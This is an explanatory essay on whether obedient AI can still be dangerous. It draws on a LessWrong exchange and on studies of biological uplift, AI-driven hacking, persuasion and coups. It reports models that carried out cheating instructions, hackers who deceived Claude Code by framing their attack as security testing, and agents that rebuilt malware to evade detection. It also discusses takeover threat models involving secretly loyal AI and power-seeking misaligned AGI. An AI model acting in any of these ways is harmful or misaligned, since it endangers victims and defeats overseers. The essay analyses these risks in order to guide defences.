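# Whether AI Can Be Dangerous Under Human Control, and Whether Autonomous Workers Can Be Useful Without General AI

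## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the field focuses on loss of control, in which a capable system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. If loss of control is the only danger, an obedient AI is safe, and a society could have the benefits of automation by building only machines it can control. Making AI obedient solves only part of the problem if there are other dangers.

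### The 2014 exchange

A commenter called rlsj stated the first view compactly on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI, mostly under usernames: "An AI can be dangerous only if it escapes our control." The comment appeared in *Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people. Another participant, SteveG, had argued that systems much weaker than people in some respects might still be extremely dangerous, and KatjaGrace then asked what the dangerous characteristics might be.

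rlsj thought the real question was whether people must risk giving up control to get the usefulness they need or want. rlsj's answer was that they probably need not, because autonomous laborers, assembly-line workers, clerks and low-level managers would be useful without that risk and would suffice for a society of abundance. (Abundance means enough goods and services for everyone to live well with little paid work. rlsj wrote only about producing them, which is a separate problem from distributing them.) rlsj left open whether such workers could operate without artificial general intelligence, and proposed letting the robots develop to find out. An anonymous commenter answered "Probably", arguing that most low-level jobs hardly engage the general intelligence of the people who do them.

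KatjaGrace questioned the word "control", asking in what sense an autonomous laborer is under our control and how anyone would tell that it had escaped. rlsj replied that we could tell by its behavior, because it would do something "neither ordered nor wanted". rlsj compared the machine to a human laborer with an IQ of about 90, whom an employer would lose control of only if an agitator filled his head with contrary ideas. rlsj said censorship would prevent that, and did not consider censorship for robots a horrible regime.

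A commenter called leplen had a different experience, in which computers got out of control by doing exactly what leplen ordered, which was often not what leplen wanted. rlsj repeated the test that a system is out of control if it does something neither ordered nor wanted. leplen agreed, but pointed out that a system can also be out of control while following its orders exactly.

This objection is stronger than rlsj seems to have noticed. An action can be ordered or not, and wanted or not, and rlsj's test counts only one of the four combinations as an escape. A machine that follows an order and does damage nobody wanted still counts as under control. It is therefore dangerous without having escaped, which makes the claim about danger false by rlsj's own definition. rlsj could keep the claim by counting leplen's case as an escape, but "control" would then mean something closer to getting what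 one wants.

Sebastian_Hagen doubted that anyone would stop at the proposed workers, but did not address whether they would be safe. Hagen wrote that a well-integrated society capable of consensus might stop there, but "This is not our society." Stronger AI would still offer an economic, military or ideological advantage, so fast research would continue unless the whole world coordinated. rlsj had asked who really wants general intelligence, absent proof that automating production requires it. Hagen's comment implies that anyone with a rival would want it.

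### Operators, agents and general intelligence

An *operator* is the person or organization that sets an AI system's tasks and can stop it. Someone who tells a robot vacuum cleaner which rooms to clean, and can stop it with the button on its lid, is its operator. The manufacturer is not an operator unless it keeps a remote switch. When rlsj writes "our control", "our" could refer to the household, the manufacturer or everybody, so the phrase doesn't identify the operator.

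*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a human approving each step. A satellite navigator has little autonomy because it only proposes a route for a human to drive. A driverless taxi has a lot, since the passenger approves none of the turns. An autonomous system can still be under control, as when the company that runs the taxi is able to order it to pull over. So rlsj can want workers that are both autonomous and under control without contradiction, although the two may be hard to combine in practice.

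An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools or a body. For example, a program that searches for flights to Lisbon, picks one, fills in the passenger's details and pays is an agent, whereas a chatbot that lists the flights only answers a question. All the workers on rlsj's list would be agents.

*Narrow AI* is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as filtering spam. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, including work its makers did not build it for. Its breadth is like that of a good office worker who can draft a contract, repair a spreadsheet and learn a new filing system in the same week. Other definitions exist. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, reserves the term for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

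An artificial clerk that falls short of AGI need not be narrow, because there is a wide range of ability between a spam filter and an office worker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers general-purpose AI, which it defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The term refers to the range of tasks a system can perform, not how well it performs them. In February 2026 the report described the leading systems as "jagged", meaning that they were good at expert-level questions in mathematics and science but poor at some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

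*Oversight* is human checking of an AI's work or actions, before or after they take effect, much as a supervisor reads a clerk's letters before they go out. *Misuse* is deliberate harm by a person using an AI that obeys them, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam emails. *Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what a particular person or group wants, so a system can be aligned with some people and not others. For example, software that keeps gamblers at the table is well aligned with the casino, but not with a gambler who wants to stop.

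### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the writing on loss of control never defines control. The paper defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Faster-than-light travel fails this definition because nobody can plausibly attain it, and winning the lottery fails because nobody can do it reliably. The outcome also must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

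The "entity" is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. The "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach those goals, which may include people, rules and machines. Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control, which they illustrate mostly with a thermostat and a parcel company. Since rlsj had clerks in mind, the example here is a benefits office that pays housing support and uses an AI program to sort the claims.

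The office must be able to set goals and change them. Suppose it aims to pay every eligible family within two weeks. Then rents jump, and last year's income limit shuts out families who need help. An office in control revises the limit. It may fail to do so because the legislature is deadlocked, or because the office has spent so much on a program built around the old limit that nobody will pay to replace it. Chin and colleagues count the second case as a loss of control, even if the software does the task it was bought for well. Managers can also set bad goals in the first place if they overrate the software and promise a turnaround time the office cannot meet.

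It also needs a working control loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The office reads claims, decides who qualifies, pays them, and checks the results before repeating the cycle. Any stage can fail. If the office learns about need only through online forms, it will overlook elderly people who do not use them, much as a bus company in one of Chin and colleagues' examples misjudges its routes by relying on data from its app. A correct decision can still fail if the money arrives after the eviction. Outsiders can also interfere. Chin and colleagues mention "AI agent traps", online material that exploits an agent's weaknesses to make it take actions its operator never intended. Whoever sets these traps is roughly equivalent to rlsj's agitator, but is harder to censor than rlsj supposed, because a useful clerk has to read what strangers send it.

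The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated the next condition, *requisite variety*, in 1956. A system needs enough different responses, with enough strength and speed, to cope with the conditions it meets. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Similarly, the benefits office may fail when it receives a thousand appeals in one week, or a claim from someone with two part-time jobs and a foreign pension. The paper distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. The office may employ caseworkers who understand foreign pensions but forbid them to overrule the program, so the claimant goes unpaid even though the office has the capacity to handle the claim.

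Finally, the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. A fraud team given a target for the number of claims it flags will flag honest families. Something similar happened in the Netherlands between 2013 and 2019, when AI used to pick out "high-risk" benefit applicants discriminated against certain groups and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues treat this as a case of misalignment. They say the software had "presumably" come to favor features related to nationality and income patterns, and they are right to be cautious, since they inferred this from how the system behaved.

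These conditions can conflict. Caseworkers with more discretion can handle more unusual cases, but they also have more ways to depart from the office's aims. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between variety and alignment, and rlsj's question about usefulness and control is a version of it.

The paper also expresses the definition as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It is in control in general if it only ever chooses pairs of goals and systems for which the answer is "yes". The benefits office, for example, might be in control of paying on time but not of paying the right people. The paper therefore advises always asking *who* is in control, and at *what level*.

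One weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let the entity and its circumstances determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". An office that gives up on fairness and aims only to answer its mail would then pass their test every time. They do count replacing good goals with worse ones as a failure, but only if the new goals are unattainable or endanger a higher goal that the entity still holds. A society that had slowly learned to want less could easily pass, even though the definition is meant to detect that sort of decline.

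### What the claim means under each reading

Most writing on AI risk uses "control" to mean people's power over AI systems. Chin and colleagues place the international report in this tradition, describing it as concerned with AI systems that operate outside human control. The report's structure fits that description. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they list loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability.

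Their report discusses human autonomy elsewhere, among the systemic risks. They describe it as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, which is very nearly what Chin and colleagues mean by control. They cite a finding that clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This could happen even if the software did everything it was told to do. The two works cover many of the same losses but apply the word "control" to different ones.

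*Operator control* means that the operator can direct, correct and stop the system. *Escape* is a breach of that control, in which the AI acts outside the limits its operator set or the operator can no longer stop it. *Containment* means keeping a system inside those limits, which is a narrower aim than operator control. *Social control* means that people at large can still set goals for their society and reach them.

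If "control" means social control, rlsj's sentence is close to true by definition. Social control is people's ability to reach their goals. People want to stay alive, fed and free, so an AI that seriously threatens those things threatens their control. But control requires only reliability, so a society can control road safety and still have fatal crashes. A majority can also reach its goals through an AI that ruins a minority, and whether "people at large" have then lost control depends on whom one asks.

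On this reading, we learn almost nothing about machines from the claim. Chin and colleagues insist that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. So the claim doesn't show that an obedient AI clerk is harmless, because thousands of them might cause that disruption.

If control means operator control, the sentence becomes the factual claim that no AI will do serious harm while its operator can direct, correct and stop it. A single good counterexample would refute it. The operator may want the harm, or may order something without seeing what it will do, as in leplen's complaint. Or each operator may get what he asked for while people in general lose their influence over the outcome, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The categories that Bengio and colleagues use already allow for such cases, since neither malicious use nor systemic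 harm depends on an AI escaping control. Judging how large these dangers are requires evidence as well as categories.

The two readings are easy to confuse, and rlsj's argument relies on that confusion. The claim about danger sounds obvious because it is nearly so in the social sense. But the conclusion that autonomous clerks and laborers would be safe requires the operator sense, in which the claim is not obvious at all.

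### The best case for the claim

A defender of rlsj can still say a good deal for the factual version, starting with responsibility. When a burglar forces a door with a crowbar, the police look for the burglar. An obedient AI likewise adds to what a person can do but has no purposes of its own, so the user is responsible for the harm, and societies have long had courts and prisons for harmful users. The defender can treat leplen's case the same way, since an operator who gives a careless order has made a mistake, like a homeowner who gives a builder the wrong measurements.

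The defender can add that an operator in control can correct mistakes. If the program rejects the wrong families, the office can switch it off, pay what it owes and fix the fault. Chin and colleagues themselves observe that control often returns once someone repairs the underlying failure, and that trouble at a lower level need not spread upward. They cite the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured but sank because the iceberg opened five. The power to stop a machine helps keep failures local, and a society can absorb many local failures.

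The most serious consideration is the scale of the harm. Harm from an obedient system ends when its operator has what he wants, runs out of money, or goes to jail, but a capable system that nobody can stop has no such endpoint. Repair, compensation and punishment all depend on the damage stopping long enough to carry them out. If only an uncontrolled AI can do unlimited harm, keeping control deserves priority over everything else.

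The argument from responsibility is sound, but it only shows who is to blame for a harm, and having someone to blame doesn't reduce the danger. If an obedient AI lets one burglar rob as many homes as a thousand burglars could, the victims have reason to call it dangerous. The argument from correction is incomplete, because the power to stop a machine protects people only if someone with that power notices the harm and wants it to end. In the Dutch case, the program that scored benefit claims had no means of resisting a shutdown, yet the discrimination went on for years.

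The argument from scale is the hardest to answer, but it only supports the claim that the *worst* dangers come from AI that has escaped human control, which is weaker than the claim rlsj made. Even the weaker claim assumes that operators are restrained. An operator's own aims and other people's ability to stop him limit the harm an obedient system does, but both limits may be weak for a government at war or a ruler with no rivals left.

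## People who use an obedient AI to do harm

Control over an AI helps an operator who wants to hurt people. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners, posing as their bank. The system is under human control, since he can direct, correct and stop it whenever he likes. If engineers make the model follow instructions more faithfully, his letters improve. Someone other than the operator has to protect the pensioners, such as the company that supplies the model, the bank or the police.

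### What the AI adds

A person who wants to do harm also needs skill and labor. AI can supply both, by explaining a subject he never studied or writing ten thousand letters overnight. Technical safeguards and practical obstacles may still stop him. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run *classifiers*, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the worst ones. Beyond these safeguards, a bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a poisoner needs equipment and manual skill.

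An obedient AI can greatly increase a person's ability to do harm if they lacked only the know-how, but it helps little if they also lack something it can't supply, such as a laboratory. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy, and that it may begin with a system that works just as its makers intended.

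### Beginners and experts in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

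The main measure was whether participants finished all three central tasks. Four participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further into procedures they didn't finish. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

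The trial can't rule out that AI helps beginners. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. A much larger effect is unlikely, at least for these models, which are now more than a year old. The trial also provided a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

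Experts may gain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, covers tests with trained biologists and chemists. The company concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. As a precaution, it assumes that the model can also help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For entirely new weapons, it judges that the model can't replace the few world-leading specialists an attacker would need, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

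The strongest evidence came from a benign exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone practiced in using language models, and three teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, there were only six teams, none of them worked without the model, and nobody carried out the plans. In another exercise, five teams worked on catastrophic attack scenarios on paper. They reported that AI gave moderate to high help with most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

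These findings don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who measured whether beginners could do the hands-on work. Anthropic mostly measured planning by people with doctorates, and found in its chemistry tests that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Testers also saw the model carry on with plans after it had detected flaws in them. That kind of obedience makes the model less useful for doing harm, especially for beginners, who can't catch the mistakes as an expert can. AI therefore seems to help most where people already have training and laboratories. There are fewer such people than beginners, but the physical obstacles hinder them less.

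Anthropic responded by releasing the model in two forms with the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers block requests in risky areas of biology and hacking or pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next version. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so a thief who steals the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic admits that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model if it made a determined attempt, though the company doesn't think such states are prioritizing this.

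### Hackers who need less help

Computer crime has fewer physical obstacles, and there are real cases to study. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers, whom Anthropic linked with "high confidence" to the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organizations and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking in. They first had to deceive the model by presenting the job as legitimate security testing. But unlike an agent that acts beyond its orders, Claude was doing what its users wanted, and they could stop it at any time.

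In this case the hackers operated the system, but Anthropic also had some control over it and cut them off, which helped the victims. Anthropic could not have done this if the hackers had been running a copy of the model on their own machines.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage group each sustained campaigns against many victims, work that would have required a team of skilled people a year earlier. The humans mostly chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents had stolen. In one case, criminals stole login data for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned and found that how well users orchestrate the AI's work now separates high-risk users from low-risk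 ones, as technical skill no longer does.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The company sells both the model and the safeguards, and it can describe only the people it caught. It also can't say what the same hackers would have done without Claude. Still, the cases show an AI supplying skill and labor for actual crimes, which no laboratory exercise can show.

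Not all the users were criminals in the ordinary sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) cites cases of state surveillance and weapons software, and links the cases in Anthropic's account to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says some users had built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. A system that found them would be working as intended.

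### Persuasion for hire

Fraudsters and propagandists are also limited by how many conversations a person can hold in a day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could replace skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

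The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI beat them by another 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed.

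Speed mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. People whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that it had lied to them, so a dishonest operator might use false claims without arousing much more suspicion.

In the last experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The method does not depend on the cause being a good one.

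Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no effect on a new donation decision. This fading is somewhat reassuring about slow changes in public opinion, but a swindler needs to persuade a victim only until the victim sends the money. A better reason for doubt is that the researchers paid people to take part. Most people don't give a stranger 14 minutes of their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well.

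### Orders that a person might refuse

Human helpers can get in the way of someone who wants to do harm, because they have consciences or at least worry about getting caught. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues examined what happens when machines replace these helpers, using 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, which gave them an incentive to lie.

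When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. In one version, they instead gave a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and let it report for them, and only 12–16% stayed honest. They didn't have to tell the machine to lie, which presumably made them more comfortable cheating. People also wrote instructions for human helpers and for language models, and the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully. A task-specific warning against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

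The stakes were small, and a person who cheats on a die roll for pocket money may never do anything worse. But the experiment isolates two effects that could matter at any scale. A machine can make it easier for someone to give a bad order, and it is less likely than a person to refuse one.

Autonomous weapons take this further, because they can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Some are very simple. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects the kind of radar it is set to attack, then dives into it and explodes. It is nowhere near AGI, but it can kill the radar's crew while working as intended.

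So rlsj's preference for narrow machines doesn't remove this danger, though it may reduce others. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and that a well-designed one might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened conscript. That may be true when the person giving the orders wants to spare bystanders. If he wants to kill them, a conscript might deliberately shoot over their heads, which an obedient machine wouldn't do.

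### Seizing power without soldiers

A ruler who wants to break the law on a large scale has always needed many people to help him. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the government found someone else to do it. Even so, a ruler who fears refusal has to consider what his soldiers, police and officials will put up with, and this protects people who have no power of their own. (Workers who can strike have a similar hold over him.)

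Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe several ways this could happen, which could combine.

One is open replacement, in which a head of state or a military commander swaps human staff for AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He may not plan a coup at first. He may make the switch because the machines are cheaper or because a rival country has deployed its own. But once the machines do enough of the work, he can have an illegal order carried out without anyone's support.

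Another route is secret loyalty, in which the leaders of an AI project build systems that appear to serve the army or the government but really serve those leaders. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after deployment. The official chain of command would wrongly believe that it had operator control. If AI systems also help to build their successors, they might pass the hidden loyalty on to them.

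In the last route, a few officials in a company or government get exclusive use of AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They use it to gain more power, step by step, until nobody can stop them, and they need neither robots nor infiltration to do it. Restricting access to a model like Mythos 5 protects the public from criminals, but it also gives a few people capabilities that others lack. Hackenburg and colleagues see a similar problem in persuasion, where a company could influence contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

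Nobody has carried out such a coup, and no government could run its army and ministries on today's AI alone. The argument concerns much more capable systems. Even with those, the people being replaced would have to let it happen, and soldiers and legislators might see what was coming and object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's routes to a coup are most plausible where it is hard to see the danger or object in time, because the replacement is gradual, each step has a respectable reason, or the AI's loyalty is secret. Rules about whom the machines will obey should therefore be set during the transition, while human refusal can still make a difference.

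### The dilemma of alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a dilemma about AGI, which they define as AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. If its goals differ from those of its designers, it may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If its goals match theirs, the designers can use it to take power themselves. Making AI obey its controllers can therefore raise the risk that they misuse it.

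The second half of the argument assumes that misuse requires a reliable tool. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with many steps if his AI keeps pursuing something else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI with *static* alignment shares its controllers' current goals, but may not adjust if they change their minds. An AI with *dynamic* alignment changes its goals when theirs change. Dynamic alignment guards better against an AI drifting away from human wishes, but it is also more useful to a conspirator, who will surely have to change his plans.

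A critic could challenge the first half of the dilemma by denying that a misaligned AI would seek much power. Its goals might be limited in time and scope, or its behavior might come from a collection of habits instead of one overriding aim. Seeking extreme power also has downsides, and a moderate amount might be enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think these objections have some merit. But they reply that developers have strong incentives to give AI open-ended goals and the ability to plan, and that taking power would require little effort from a system far more capable than people. If they are wrong, the dilemma weakens, because society could accept a less obedient AI at a lower risk.

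The second half also has a gap, which they point out. Only people whose goals an aligned AI leaves out have reason to fear it. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests count, the dilemma disappears, at least in theory.

Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. The same method works for raters with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. So even if a company built an AI to serve all of humanity, someone who got hold of it could retrain it to serve only themselves. The risk of misuse therefore depends largely on who can access the model's inner workings.

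### Sharing control, and limiting it by law

The dilemma changes if several people share the powers that make up operator control. If a president commands an army of drones, but a court, a parliamentary committee and the manufacturer can each ground them, a coup becomes harder. A disaster in which the drones malfunction and the president fails to notice also becomes less likely. Sharing the power to stop the drones reduces both dangers, so that part of control poses no dilemma.

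Retraining, however, should require several people to agree, because anyone who can do it alone can make the drones loyal to himself. This slows urgent repairs, but the drones can stay on the ground in the meantime.

An army that many people can switch off is less useful in wartime, and an enemy might steal one of the switches. A government with a powerful rival will be tempted to give the president sole control and promise to restore the safeguards later. Secret loyalties are a worse problem, because an AI that is secretly loyal to someone else may ignore the committee's order to shut down. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want auditors to check systems for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

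The law could also limit what the drones will do. Their makers might train them to refuse an order to fire on parliament, as a good soldier would. This deliberately takes some control away from the operator. If the drones misjudge the law, they may also refuse a legitimate order, and if nobody can overrule them, the first horn of the dilemma applies again on a small scale. If the president can overrule them, the limit won't restrain him. The limit works best when the power to overrule the drones belongs to someone the president can't appoint or dismiss.

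The dilemma therefore holds in full when the same few people can both command an AI and retrain it, but it is much weaker when others can stop the system and check how it has changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a compatible view by a different argument. They think many social measures, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside assessment before release and making companies liable for harm, would reduce the danger from both misaligned AI and misuse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it prevents a few companies from monopolizing the technology but also lets anyone with a large enough computer remove the model's safeguards.

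### Defenses outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defenses against misuse should focus less on the model and more *downstream*, where the harm would happen, such as in email filters, on victims' computers and at banks. Their reason is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the difference depends on information missing from the request. For example, an honest email asking someone to pay an invoice and a fraudulent one can be identical. A model that refused to write such emails would be useless to honest businesses. Defenders can also use AI themselves, for instance to find weaknesses in software before criminals do.

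This argument is strong when applied to everyday crime. Many of these defenses already exist, and they work whether the criminal used a chatbot or wrote the email himself. They also don't rely on every developer being careful. The difficulty that Hong and colleagues' participants had at the laboratory bench also supports the argument, since they still had to carry out the physical work after getting knowledge from a model.

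*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises of arguments from interviews on a popular podcast. In that reconstruction, the AI scientist Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to appear after every breakthrough, as they have throughout history. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block persuasive attacks the way filters block spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagrees, arguing that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance with an existential threat. He was talking about controlling superintelligence, but the speed of recovery matters for misuse too.

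Some attacks may outpace defenses. One group in Anthropic's account of misuse had apparent links to Russian intelligence and targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malicious software, and rebuilt the software if they had. Security companies used to slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, which forced the attackers to make new ones. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around such defenses faster than defenders can produce them. The company has found one group working this way, which isn't enough to show that defenders are losing overall, and in this case the model's supplier was able to interrupt the attack upstream.

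Defenders have even less time to respond to a biological attack. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines that December. Even at that extraordinary speed, the vaccines came after the virus had spread around the world. Better ventilation, monitoring and vaccine production would all help against a deliberate outbreak, but they take years to build. Until they are in place, having the model refuse harmful requests or restricting access to its weights may be worthwhile even if it only delays an attacker.

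Downstream defenses also need somebody to run them. A bank can protect its customers from a fraudster because the fraudster doesn't own the bank. But a head of government who misuses AI may already command the police, the courts and the agency that is supposed to detect the attack.

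## Harm from AI that stays within its orders

An obedient system can also do serious harm that nobody wants. In 2014, leplen complained that computers got out of control by following orders exactly, but the complaint was already old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. The machinery works perfectly, but by the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell.

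The owner wanted bottles only if people would buy them, but thought this too obvious to mention. A human foreman would probably have asked about the full warehouse. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that we cannot intervene, we had better be sure we gave it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

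He also saw that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. The owner of the bottle factory could have switched it off at any time, but the information reached him six months late.

Wiener worried mainly about machines that learn, but he pointed out that a machine can outrun its owner just by being faster, even if it is no more intelligent than he is. An omission in its instructions does the most damage when the machine applies them to thousands of cases before anyone checks and people treat the results as settled.

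### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple automation that matched records and did arithmetic, without machine learning. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages, and expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The program took a person's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who couldn't explain it received a demand for repayment.

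Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a café from July to December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The program divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 for each fortnight she was on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but the instruction to average income works only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia concluded that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials responsible.

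Before automation, an officer looked into each case before deciding whether to send a letter. The department made only about 20,000 such interventions a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. Automation removed that check and left recipients to find the mistakes. This was hard because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find old payslips, and if they failed, the program's estimate became a debt.

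According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and money from their bank accounts.

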